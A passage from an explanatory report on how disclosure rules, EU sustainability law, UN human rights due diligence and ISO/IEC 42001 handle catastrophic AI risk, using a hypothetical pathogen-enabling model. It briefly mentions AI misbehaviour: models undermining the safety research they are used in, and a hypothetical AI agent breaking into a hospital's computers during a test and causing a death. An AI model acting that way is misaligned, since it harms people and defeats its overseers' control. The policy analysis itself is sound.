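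Anthropic's founders are extremely undiversified, each holding a stake in the company worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal gain from a risky release, though the charities they support would still receive more if the shares rose. Share structures that protect a company's mission from impatient investors also limit the influence of investors who want more caution.

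Even a fund that owned every company and could outvote the founders would count a death as a loss only to the extent that it lowered share prices. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended 2020 about 16% higher than it began, although COVID-19 killed roughly 350,000 Americans that year. Government spending and low interest rates explain much of the market's recovery, but the deaths also did little to reduce corporate profits, because most of those who died were old and retired.

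## Financial materiality and double materiality

Shareholders and others can press a company about a danger only if they know it exists. A company can't publish everything it knows, so reporting rules use a test called materiality to determine what it must disclose. The test was developed in American law to serve investors. The European Union (EU) has added a second test, based on a company's effects on people and places. This could require a company to report the risk of a catastrophe that would harm outsiders, even if it would cost the company little.

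### What investors have to know

A matter is financially material if it could affect a company's finances enough to influence investors. The US Supreme Court set the American standard in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), holding that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the court applied this standard to events that may never happen. Their materiality depends on how probable they are and how large they would be "in light of the totality of the company activity", which means that size is measured relative to the company.

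The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) writes reporting standards that a growing number of countries outside the US have adopted. Its general standard, IFRS S1 (2023), covers sustainability risks that could reasonably be expected to affect a company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. Information about these risks is material if leaving it out could influence the decisions of investors and lenders. Under the standard, companies should also consider unlikely events with large effects, but only effects on their own cash flows.

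### Catastrophe in Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and devoted 93 of the document's 335 pages to these factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse advanced AI, turn it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

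So a company can put even human extinction into a document written for investors, but Anthropic describes these dangers by what they would do to Anthropic. If its models improve faster than its safety measures, the result could be "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", which could hurt the business. If criminals do damage with its models, that would hurt the company too. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage warning that the models Anthropic uses for its own safety research could behave in unintended ways, undermining that research and introducing vulnerabilities into future models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* gives the general warning that failing to manage AI safety could damage the company's brand, business, financial condition and results.

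In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic covers what AI could cost its shareholders but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam, and found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skills among people who rely on AI. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement".

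Chakravorti's examples of missing harms are a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills eroded and a Kenyan worker who labelled traumatic content. None of these cases involved Anthropic's models, so their absence from its prospectus is unsurprising. His main point still holds, but it isn't really a criticism of Anthropic's lawyers. A prospectus exists to tell investors what could go wrong for them, and he grants that this one does so "with unusual zeal".

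The length of a company's risk disclosure isn't much of a guide to its candor either. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares Anthropic's 69,800 words of risk factors with Meta's 15,600, but also with the 50,400 from Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that has not been accused of endangering humanity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays the danger down.

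### Double materiality, step by step

Impact materiality tests whether a company's effect on people or the environment is significant, regardless of its financial effect on the company. Under double materiality, a company must report a matter if it passes either the financial or the impact test. The EU made this rule law in 2022 with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD). The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) explain how companies should apply it.

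Suppose the developer in the running example applies the ESRS before releasing its model. It first maps its activities, its suppliers and customers, and the people any of these might affect. Then it lists the actual and potential impacts connected to its own operations or its value chain, including through its products. A pathogen that a user makes with the model's help is connected to the product, even though the developer never wanted it made.

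The developer then rates the severity of each harmful impact on three criteria, which the EU took from the United Nations' principles on business and human rights:

- Scale is how grave the harm is. Here people die.
- Scope is how widespread it is. The pathogen kills 100,000 people, probably in many countries.
- Irremediable character is how far anyone could put the harm right. A manufacturer can restock a poisoned fishery, at least in part, but nobody can restore the dead.

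Any one of the three can be enough to make an impact severe, and the pathogen is severe on all of them.

For harm that hasn't happened yet, the developer considers likelihood as well as severity. It normally weighs the two together, but if the harm would violate human rights, which include the right to life, severity takes precedence. This differs greatly from the severity scales companies use in ERM. Suppose the developer also worries that employers will use its model to screen job applicants and that the model will unfairly reject 50,000 of them. It rates this harm 3 for severity and 4 for likelihood, and the pathogen 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood. Multiplying the ratings puts the unfair screening first, at 12 to 5, while the EU's rule puts the pathogen first.

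EFRAG, which drafts the ESRS, also doesn't let the developer offset the harm with the good it does. Directors who cared only about humanity could justify the release that way in the previous section, because they expected it to save 1,000 people and kill ten. The developer may report the medical benefit, but as a separate item.

The rule leaves the developer some discretion. The ESRS set no numerical threshold for severity or likelihood, so the company chooses its own, and the precedence given to severity doesn't require it to report every imaginable disaster. A developer that saw no realistic chance of the pathogen scenario could leave it out. An auditor has to check the report, but auditors trained in accounting are poorly placed to dispute a biosecurity estimate.

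The ESRS's standard topics also fit the case badly. They cover consumers and end-users, and communities affected by a company's operations or value chain, with examples such as land, water and sanitation. Victims of a pandemic needn't be users, and they don't belong to any one community. The standards require a company to write its own disclosure when they don't adequately cover a material matter, so the developer would have to write one.

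### The release under both tests

For the financial test, the developer is again worth $20 billion, so its expected loss from the pathogen is $2 million, or 0.01% of its value. Suppose the unfair screening has a 50% chance of happening and would lead to a $10 million settlement.

| Event | Financial test | Impact test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the model to make the pathogen | Expected loss of $2 million | 100,000 deaths that nobody can remedy |
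| The model unfairly rejects job applicants | Expected loss of $5 million | 50,000 people lose a chance of work, which employers could partly remedy |
| The developer postpones the release for a year | $3 billion less revenue | No harm to outsiders |

The financial test ranks the pathogen last. The postponement, which would protect the public, is easily the most important event for investors, and a listed developer would certainly have to disclose it to them.

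Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that a discrepancy below 5% is immaterial. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, have warned since 1999 against relying on that number alone. The pathogen's release would have to be 500 times as likely, a 1-in-20 chance, before its expected cost reached 5% of the developer's value. At that probability, the expected death toll would be 5,000 people.

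In practice, lawyers would look beyond the expected loss. An investor may well want to know about a small chance of losing everything, and the developer would probably include a warning about misuse, as Anthropic did. The financial test can therefore lead a company to mention a catastrophe, but it gives the company no reason to report how many people would die unless that number affects shareholders' losses. Once the company is judgment-proof, it no longer does.

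### Which AI developers the EU rules cover

As adopted in 2022, the CSRD was expected to cover about 50,000 companies. Businesses complained about the burden, and in February 2026 the EU adopted amendments, as part of the Omnibus package, that removed the great majority of those companies from the directive's scope. For financial years from 2027, an EU company has to report only if it has more than 1,000 employees on average and more than €450 million of annual turnover. In December 2025, EFRAG also proposed a shorter version of the ESRS, which has 61% fewer mandatory data points but keeps double materiality and the precedence of severity for human rights.

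Most of the largest AI developers are American, and a different rule applies to them. A group with a parent outside the EU is covered if it has had more than €450 million of turnover in the EU in each of the last two years and has an EU subsidiary or branch with more than €200 million. Its first report will cover the 2028 financial year and appear in 2029. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are far above these thresholds. (An EU subsidiary that is itself large enough can have to report a year earlier.)

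Anthropic very probably qualifies too. thezvi puts its revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 at $35 billion, so it would need to earn only about 1.5% of that in the EU to pass the group threshold. It sells to European customers through an Irish company. OpenAI has a similar arrangement and higher reported revenue. Mistral, the best-known European developer, had fewer than 1,000 employees when lawmakers agreed the changes in December 2025, so it would not have been covered then, but it has been growing quickly.

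The directive requires groups based outside the EU to report their impacts but not sustainability risks to their own finances. This is almost the reverse of a prospectus, and in principle it is the information that Chakravorti wants. But the EU can enforce this requirement only through the local subsidiary or branch. If the parent withholds information, the subsidiary must publish what it has and state that the parent didn't provide the rest.

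### What companies disclose about AI

Large companies have so far disclosed little about the most severe AI risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They searched 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model did the first coding, and people checked the results.

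Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, plus or minus eight percentage points. This was an easy test to pass, since a company only had to recognize that a risk existed or was relevant. Of the top 100, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risk but only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging a risk.

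| AI risk | Share of the 100 largest companies acknowledging it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

The risks near the top are ones for which a company might be sued, fined or robbed. These include "weapons and cyberattacks", a category that covers biological weapons but also criminals who use AI to write malware. Many of the companies that acknowledged this risk were probably thinking of attacks on themselves.

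Saeri and colleagues compared these answers with 272 AI risk experts' ratings of how severe each risk could be between 2025 and 2030. They found no correlation between severity and acknowledgement. The estimate was slightly negative (−0.16), but with only 24 risks, the data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a modest positive one. The experts may also overrate severity, since people who study AI risk for a living tend to think it is serious.

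Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. This result is more telling than a mining company's silence about misalignment, which means very little. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither was publicly listed when the researchers drew the sample in December 2025. Anthropic's prospectus now covers misalignment at length, so the study probably understates what the leading developers acknowledge today.

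An earlier study, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 30,000 annual filings with the SEC. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies wrote mostly about legal and competitive risks, often in generic terms, as one would expect in filings meant for investors. But Saeri and colleagues also searched companies' websites, ethics principles and sustainability reports, where no rule confines companies to financial risk, and found few mentions of the gravest dangers there either. Materiality rules therefore can't be the only reason companies rarely mention them.

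### Do impacts become financial in time?

Defenders of financial materiality reply that harm to outsiders tends to become a cost to the company eventually, as the public learns of it, campaigners organize and governments legislate. Five organizations that set sustainability standards called this "dynamic materiality" in a joint statement in 2020. If the defenders are right, a company that looks far enough ahead will find most of its serious impacts among its financial risks, and a separate impact test adds little.

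The asbestos claims against Johns-Manville are a good example, since the people who breathed the fibers had borne nearly all of the harm for decades before the claims. COSO and WBCSD cite the Brazilian meat company JBS, which lost 31% of its equity value between 2015 and 2017 amid allegations of contaminated meat, corruption, deforestation and slave labor. JBS is weaker evidence than it looks, because COSO and WBCSD attribute the most direct effect to poor governance, and deforestation may have contributed very little to the fall.

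Such cases are also a biased sample, because harm that became expensive is easier to find than harm that didn't. Research on reputational penalties suggests that harm which costs shareholders nothing is common when the victims are strangers to the company.

Even where the argument holds, it depends on time passing. People must notice the harm while the company still exists, trace it to the company and make the company pay, and other companies must then learn from the example. Suppose instead that the pathogen arrives without warning and the developer doesn't survive it. Under the financial test, the danger is valued at $2 million until that day and at $20 billion on the day itself, which is too late to influence a decision about the release. The developer would also not survive to correct the figure in a later annual report.

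The argument fails completely for extinction. Discussing whether to buy Anthropic's shares or its bonds, thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". Suppose there is a chance *q* that this happens, and that otherwise the stock is expected to pay *S* and the bond *B*. An investor who cares only about the expected payoff prefers the stock if

$$(1 - q) \times S > (1 - q) \times B$$

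Both sides contain the same factor, so it cancels, and the investor should buy the stock whenever *S* is greater than *B*. This is true whether *q* is one in a million or one in four. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Few facts could matter more to an investor as a human being, but this one doesn't help her choose between two securities. (It might persuade her to save less and take more holidays.)

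Warnings before a catastrophe are probably the best hope for financial materiality, and a defender could fairly call it convenient to assume there will be none. Real developers run tests, have near misses and cause smaller accidents, and the break-ins of 2026 brought government inquiries well before anyone died. Anthropic's prospectus already includes some of this. But these warnings become material through the cost of the public's reaction, such as new regulation. A dangerous test result that stays inside the company provokes no reaction, and the public can't react beforehand if the pandemic is the first sign of trouble it sees.

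### Should companies report only to investors?

Cost is the most common argument for keeping to financial materiality. The European Commission estimated that the original CSRD would cost companies €3.6 billion a year, or roughly €72,000 each. That is a real expense for a mid-sized manufacturer, but Anthropic, which had $16.8 billion of revenue in its latest quarter, takes in that much in less than a minute. A large developer could afford to comply, even though it would pay many times the average.

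Comparability is a better argument for the financial test. Investors can compare two losses in dollars, but there is no accepted unit for comparing a death with a polluted river, and companies that choose their own thresholds will produce reports that are hard to compare. Saeri and colleagues propose a standard set of AI risks for every company, with additions that depend on its sector and its role in AI, which would make it easier to see which companies had left out a risk. The standard set wouldn't provide a common unit, but the financial test has one only because it leaves out most of the harm.

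A law can require a company to publish how it may affect outsiders while its directors go on working for shareholders, much as a food company must print the sugar content on the packet without having to sell less sugar. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that a manager who has to serve two masters is answerable to neither. Directors with one clear duty are easier to hold to account, and a company that must satisfy everyone can excuse almost any decision. The discussion of public benefit corporations supports this argument to some extent, but it concerns how directors should make decisions, so it does not apply to a law that only requires disclosure.

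An annual report may not be the right place to disclose these risks. Some details of what a model can do with pathogens would help attackers if a developer published them. A safety regulator could examine those details in private and ask harder questions than an accountant can. Impact reporting adds less where such a regulator exists, but without one, people outside the company have few other ways to learn what harm it thinks it might cause them.

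### Reporting a danger without reducing it

Under the CSRD, the developer could describe the pathogen in full, state that it has no target for reducing the risk, and release the model the next day. The ESRS require a company to disclose its policies, actions and targets on a material impact. If it has none, it must say so, and then it has complied. (A separate EU directive on due diligence does require some companies to act.)

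The disclosure may not reach the people who manage the company's risks. COSO and WBCSD found in 2018 that the issues in companies' sustainability reports didn't always match those in their risk disclosures. Companies said the sustainability issues were hard to measure in money, and that these issues seemed less important because sustainability specialists handled them separately from the risk team.

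Publication can still change behavior. Saeri and colleagues cite a study by Downar and others of British listed companies that had to start publishing their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European companies without the requirement, although the rule didn't require any cuts. Emissions are easier to track than the risk of a pandemic, because a company can calculate them every year from the fuel it burns. A developer would have to estimate a 1-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic, and under pressure to report a smaller number, it could simply revise the estimate.

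## Human rights due diligence and risk to rights-holders

The United Nations expects a company that might harm people to look for the danger, act on it, check whether the action worked and, finally, report what it did. These four steps come from the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which the political scientist John Ruggie wrote and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously.

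The principles aren't law, but lawmakers and judges borrow from them. Sherman (2021), in *Human Rights Due Diligence and Corporate Governance*, describes how a Dutch court used them that year when it ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions. (An appeals court later removed the target.)

Human rights due diligence is about risks to rights-holders, the people whose human rights a company's activities may affect. In the running example, anyone the pathogen might kill is a rights-holder, even someone who has never heard of the developer.

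### Assess, act, track, communicate

The UN's human rights due diligence has four steps. An AI developer would first assess whom its model could harm and how, with help from human rights experts and the people at risk. It would then act on what it found by giving somebody the responsibility and budget to prevent the harm, perhaps by training the model to refuse questions about pathogens or by withholding it from release. Third, it would track whether the safeguards work, using outsiders' feedback as well as its own tests. Finally, it would communicate enough for outsiders to judge its response. The process should start early and continue for as long as the model is in use.

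The UN's commentary on Principle 17 allows companies to include human rights due diligence in their ERM systems, provided that it "goes beyond simply identifying and managing material risks to the company ..." and also covers risks to rights-holders. Due diligence resembles ERM partly by design. Sherman, who used to run an electric utility's ERM program, explained to Ruggie's team in 2010 how such systems could help shape due diligence.

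The proviso is easy to overlook in practice. Sherman cites a 2021 policy in which BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, asked companies to deal with "adverse human rights impacts that are material to their business". This wording excludes impacts that do not materially affect the business.

### Worst for people or worst for the company

Under Principle 14, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, its scope and whether it can be put right, the same three criteria that the EU adopted for sustainability reports. Companies that can't deal with every harm at once should, under Principle 24, begin with the most severe harms and those that a delay would make irreversible. The cost to the company doesn't affect the order, and under UN guidance likelihood matters much less than severity.

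The harms at the top of this list are a company's salient human rights issues, which means they are among the worst things the company could do to people, whether or not they are financially material.

Suppose a developer fears two leaks of private conversations with its chatbot. The first would expose 200 executives at its largest customers, who would cancel their contracts and sue. The second would expose 200 refugees to the government they fled, which might imprison their relatives. The first leak is more material because the refugees bring in almost no revenue and are unlikely to sue, but the second is more salient because it could harm people more severely.

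### Causing a harm, contributing to it or being linked to it

A company's responsibilities also depend on how it is involved in a harm. If a developer's own AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers during a test and a patient dies, the developer has caused the harm. It should stop the activity and provide remedy, such as compensation, an apology or medical care.

Suppose a company releases a model knowing that its safeguards against biological misuse don't work, and a user uses it to make a pathogen that kills people. The company has arguably contributed to the deaths, since the UN counts omissions among a company's activities. It should correct the failure, help remedy the harm, and use any leverage it has over the user to limit further harm.

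If an AI company took every reasonable precaution and a customer got around them, the resulting deaths may be only directly linked to the company's product through a business relationship. The company should still use its leverage, for instance by closing the customer's account, but it isn't expected to provide remedy.

A developer therefore has a reason to describe its involvement in a harm as linkage rather than contribution. Ruggie argued in 2017, in a dispute with a group of banks, that the two lie on a continuum. A company's position on it depends on how far it enabled the harm, whether it should have known about it and how good its precautions were. These categories fit downloadable models badly, because someone who copies a model from a public website may have no business relationship with its developer, and the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account.

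### Facebook in Myanmar

By 2018, an estimated 20 million of Myanmar's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). Researchers and activists had been warning the company since 2013 that people were using the platform to spread hatred of Muslims, including the Rohingya minority. In July 2014, two people died in riots in Mandalay after a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook. Reuters later found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for the company spoke Burmese.

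In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

Myanmar became a serious corporate risk for Facebook only the following spring. In March 2018, the head of the UN mission said publicly that social media had played a "determining role". A US senator questioned Mark Zuckerberg about it in April. In May, the non-profit consultancy BSR began the human rights assessment Facebook had commissioned.

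Facebook paid for BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), but BSR kept editorial control and used a method that followed the UN principles, according to the catalogue entry. BSR consulted about 60 people on two visits to Myanmar. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) describes a population still learning to judge what it reads online, and a minority of users trying to undermine democracy and incite violence.

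In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018), who worked on product policy at Facebook, summarized the company's view that before 2018 it hadn't been doing enough to stop people from using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". Warofka agreed that Facebook could and should do more.

The press took this as a confession. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the assessment itself gives a different impression and calls it "anodyne". A company that chooses and pays its assessor may well get a gentler report than a UN mission would write, even if it doesn't edit the report. But Facebook published the full assessment, though it had no legal duty to do so.

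The timing was a bigger failure than the wording. Under Principle 18, a company should assess its impact before it enters a market and again when social tensions rise. Ranking risks by salience would have put Myanmar near the top of Facebook's list by 2014, when people had already died, while ranking them by cost to the company would have put it near the bottom, because Facebook earned very little there. Even after the scandal, the company's total revenue grew 37% in 2018.

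Facebook has provided little remedy. It banned the army's commander-in-chief in August 2018, and in a later update to its statement on the assessment, Facebook (2018) said it had begun giving UN investigators data it had preserved that year. But when Rohingya refugees asked it to fund a $1 million education project in their camps, it replied that it didn't directly engage in philanthropy. Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that the company had contributed to the abuses and therefore owed the victims remedy, which it would not have owed if the abuses had only been linked to its platform.

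### Can one system manage both kinds of risk?

Fasterling (2016), in *Human Rights Due Diligence as Risk Management*, argues that due diligence is conceptually incompatible with the way companies ordinarily manage trouble with the public. He calls that trouble "social risk", meaning the power that people who dislike a company's conduct have over its value. Human rights risk is the harm that the company may do to people. He argues that the two differ at every stage:

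| Stage | Social risk | Human rights risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Who could hurt the company? | Whom could the company hurt? |
| Assessing | Expected loss of company value | Severity for the people affected |
| Reducing | Anything that lowers the loss, including better public relations | Only what protects the people |

People with no power over the company don't appear in the middle column, however badly it treats them. The Rohingya were nearly in this position until the UN took up their case.

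Fasterling goes further and suggests that skill at managing social risk could, in an extreme case, make people less safe. Suppose a dam would force 500 families off their land and earn a company $20 million, but protests would cost the company $30 million. The company drops the project, then hires experts who can reduce the cost of protests to $5 million by predicting and defusing them. The dam is now profitable, so the company builds it and the families lose their land.

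His solution is to make respect for human rights a corporate goal that determines strategy.

Defenders of financial materiality often reply that harm to people eventually becomes a cost to the company. TeachBHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence* quotes a UN guide that distinguishes human rights risks from risks to the enterprise but adds that "the former increasingly leads to the latter". Rogge (2022) examines this reply most closely, in *Risk, Uncertainty and the Future of Corporate Human Rights Due Diligence*. He accepts that conflict with local communities can be very expensive for mining companies, but argues that for tobacco, firearms and sugary drinks, harm to people comes with a business opportunity. He also quotes Fasterling's judgment that evidence of a regular effect on company value is "quite thin".

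Rogge is more forgiving of Ruggie and his colleagues, who told companies that respecting human rights would pay while writing principles that start from the risk to people. He compares this to walking a tightrope and thinks it got companies to take part. Showing managers that abuses can be expensive may change how they think, even if abuses aren't always expensive. But he concludes that ethical reasons should come first and economic ones should operate within them, which is close to Fasterling's position.

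Sherman makes a more practical case for integration, though he doesn't address Fasterling. He points out that COSO and WBCSD's 2018 guidance, which defines risk by the company's objectives, also recommends ranking human rights risks by their severity for the people affected. The guidance includes a heat map that gives the most severe harms priority even if they are relatively unlikely. Sherman's examples are the collapse of a mining waste dam or an oil platform and a nuclear meltdown. On such a map, the pathogen would rank above a regulator's order for a corrective project.

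This shows that one register can hold both kinds of risk. BSR's *Three Approaches for Integrating Human Rights into Corporate Risk Registers* likewise offers companies three ways to do this, which take different amounts of work. Fasterling's objection is about what happens after the risks are registered, when protecting people costs more than it saves. As with the chemical tank, a higher rating alone wouldn't change the decision. Sherman's legal argument is that directors must protect the corporation's best interests and that abuses threaten those interests, so the argument is weakest when abuses don't threaten them.

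Fasterling is therefore right that a second map isn't enough. But the corporate goal he proposes, like Anthropic's public benefit, would last only as long as the people who control the company wanted it to.

### What AI developers are asked to do

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) applies the method to AI. It was published on 19 February 2026 (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*) and is for companies that develop or use AI and others in the value chain. The guidance is voluntary and has six steps, from adopting a policy to providing remedy (Bradley, 2026, *What Companies Need to Know About the OECD’s New Guidance*).

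In *A new OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, welcomes the guidance's approach but is disappointed that it doesn't identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. This omission matters more for rare catastrophes than for familiar harms, because a company drawing up its own list of risks is likely to think of discrimination, which other companies have already been sued for, before it thinks of a pandemic.

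The OECD's voluntary guidelines for multinational companies have one means of enforcement. Governments that adhere to them must run a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints against companies. The office can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it can't order a company to do anything.

The UN working group on business and human rights reported on AI in June 2025. Its report focused on governments and companies that buy and use AI systems, so it mostly leaves out the decision to release a frontier model.

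Developers have published pieces of due diligence. When Google revised its AI principles in February 2025, it promised due diligence to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In September 2025, Microsoft used its leverage over a customer by cutting off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, but only after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

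In OpenAI's frontier safety framework of April 2025, one test for whether to track a dangerous capability is whether the resulting harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". This resembles the UN's third criterion for severity, which is whether the harm can be remedied, although OpenAI doesn't present the framework as human rights due diligence.

### What the EU directive requires

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (2024) turns much of the UN method into law. Unlike the reporting rules, it requires companies to prevent or reduce the harms they find, end those they are causing, remedy those they have caused or jointly caused, and hear complaints.

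The February 2026 amendment greatly reduced the reach of the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion of worldwide turnover, and non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU. Covered companies must comply from July 2029. Mistral is too small to be covered. The largest American technology companies are well above the threshold for non-EU companies, and Anthropic would reach it if about 5% of its $35 billion of recent revenue came from the EU.

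The amendment also removed the EU-wide rule that would have let victims sue, so victims have to rely on each country's own law. Regulators can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is about $1 billion on turnover of $35 billion. Companies have to review their measures only every five years unless they have reason to think the measures no longer work, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

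The directive's main gap for AI is that it does not require a developer to investigate what users do with its model. A company must examine its own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". This chain includes suppliers, so a developer would have to investigate how a contractor treats the workers who label its training data. On the customers' side, the chain includes only businesses that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf. A regulator could argue that releasing an unsafe model is part of the developer's own operations, but nobody has tested this argument.

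Companies also set priorities differently under the directive. They rank harms by severity and likelihood together, so a pandemic with a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening could again rank below a milder, more common harm.

### Consulting everyone

Under the UN principles, the pathogen's harm is measured as 100,000 deaths, whatever the developer is worth. Like the EU's reporting standards, the principles also rule out offsetting those deaths with the lives a new medicine might save. But Principle 24 only sets the order in which a company should address harms. If safeguards cut the chance of a pandemic from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the pandemic may still be the developer's most severe risk, and the principles don't determine whether the developer may now release the model.

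Ruggie expected companies to learn much about their human rights risks by talking to the people at risk. Rogge recounts that Ruggie saw due diligence as a dialogue and not just a calculation of probabilities. The aim of an assessment is to understand "specific impacts on specific people". This approach suited Myanmar, where local groups could read posts that Facebook's staff couldn't and knew which rumors got people killed.

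A pandemic started with an AI model's help could infect anyone on Earth, so the developer can't identify specific people to consult. Most people also know nothing about how much the model helps with virology. When a company can't consult those affected, Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights allows it to consult independent experts and civil society instead. Biosecurity experts would give the developer better information than a random sample of the public could, and they could also see test results that would be dangerous to publish.

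But consultation also gives people some influence over a risk that others impose on them, and experts can't exercise that influence for them. A developer could ask a sample of ordinary people from many countries. Anthropic did something similar in 2023, when it had about 1,000 Americans help write rules for a model's behavior. Suppose 60% of the sample would accept the 1-in-10,000 risk in exchange for better medicine. The other 40% would still be exposed, and unlike villagers below a dam, they couldn't move away.

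The developer could also ignore the answer, because the principles require companies to consult people but not to obtain their consent. Governments can claim to represent the public with more authority than a sample of people can, and they can forbid a release. If a government does forbid one, the protection comes from regulation rather than from the company's due diligence.

### When no one is left to compensate

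In the UN system, remedy is meant to help when prevention fails. If the developer in the running example were sold for its full $20 billion and all the money went to the families of the dead, they would get $200,000 for each death. But a developer whose model had just caused a pandemic would sell for far less, and nothing would be left to compensate survivors for their other losses.

Complaints procedures, which the principles also recommend, depend on somebody noticing a problem early. Facebook received complaints for years and could have acted on them. An engineered pathogen might give no such warning, although employees and outside testers could still use a complaints procedure to report weak safeguards.

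Human extinction would leave no victims to compensate and no company to pay them. The UN Guiding Principles partly allow for this, since they treat irreparable harm as more severe and say companies should address it first. The commentary on Principle 25 also counts preventing harm, for example through injunctions, as a form of remedy. A court order blocking the AI system's release would be the only useful remedy, and somebody would have to seek it beforehand, probably relying on test results that only the developer has.

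## Impact on society in AI management standards

Companies pay auditors to certify how they manage AI, so some outsiders see a developer's internal records before anything goes wrong. The main standard for this certification requires a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. This requirement seems to add what COSO's framework lacks, a place in the company's own risk process for harm to others.

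### What a certificate attests

A management system is the set of policies, roles and processes that an organization uses to pursue its objectives. An auditor who certifies one examines the process and not the product. According to an old joke, a factory could get an ISO 9001 quality certificate for concrete life jackets if it made them all to the same specification. This is unfair to ISO 9001, which also requires a company to meet its customers' requirements.

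ISO/IEC (2023) applied the same approach to AI in ISO/IEC 42001. (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes many technical standards with ISO.) Annex A lists 38 controls, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the standard with American and European rules. An accredited body audits the company, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and checks the company again every year.

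A certificate shows that the company has a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair" (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers (clause 4.3) and may leave out controls in Annex A if it documents its reasons.

### The risk assessment and the impact assessment

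ISO/IEC 42001 requires two assessments, which are easy to confuse:

| | AI risk assessment | AI system impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 6.1.2 and 8.2 | 6.1.4 and 8.4 |
| Question | What could help or hinder the company's AI objectives? | What could the system do to individuals, groups and societies? |
| Yardstick | The company's own risk criteria | None in the standard |
| What follows | Risk treatment (clause 6.1.3) | The company considers the result in its AI risk assessment |

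Controls A.5.2 to A.5.5 in Annex A add detail to the impact assessment. A.5.4 covers effects on individuals and groups, and A.5.5 covers effects on society.

The separation is only partial. A company includes a risk in its AI risk assessment because the risk could affect its objectives, but it must then assess the "potential consequences to the organization, individuals, and societies" (clause 6.1.2, quoted in Thakkar, 2024, *How to carry out ISO 42001 AI risk assessments*). A developer that rated the pathogen only by its own legal costs would therefore not meet the standard. This requirement improves on COSO's definition of impact.

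The link between the two assessments is weak. Clause 6.1.4 requires the company to "consider" the results of the impact assessment, so a company can consider an impact of 100,000 deaths and still proceed. The company also sets its own AI objectives. Annex C of the standard's final draft (ISO/IEC, 2023) suggests eleven, including safety, fairness and environmental impact, but the annex is only informative, so no company has to adopt any of them.

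### What ISO/IEC 42005 and 23894 add

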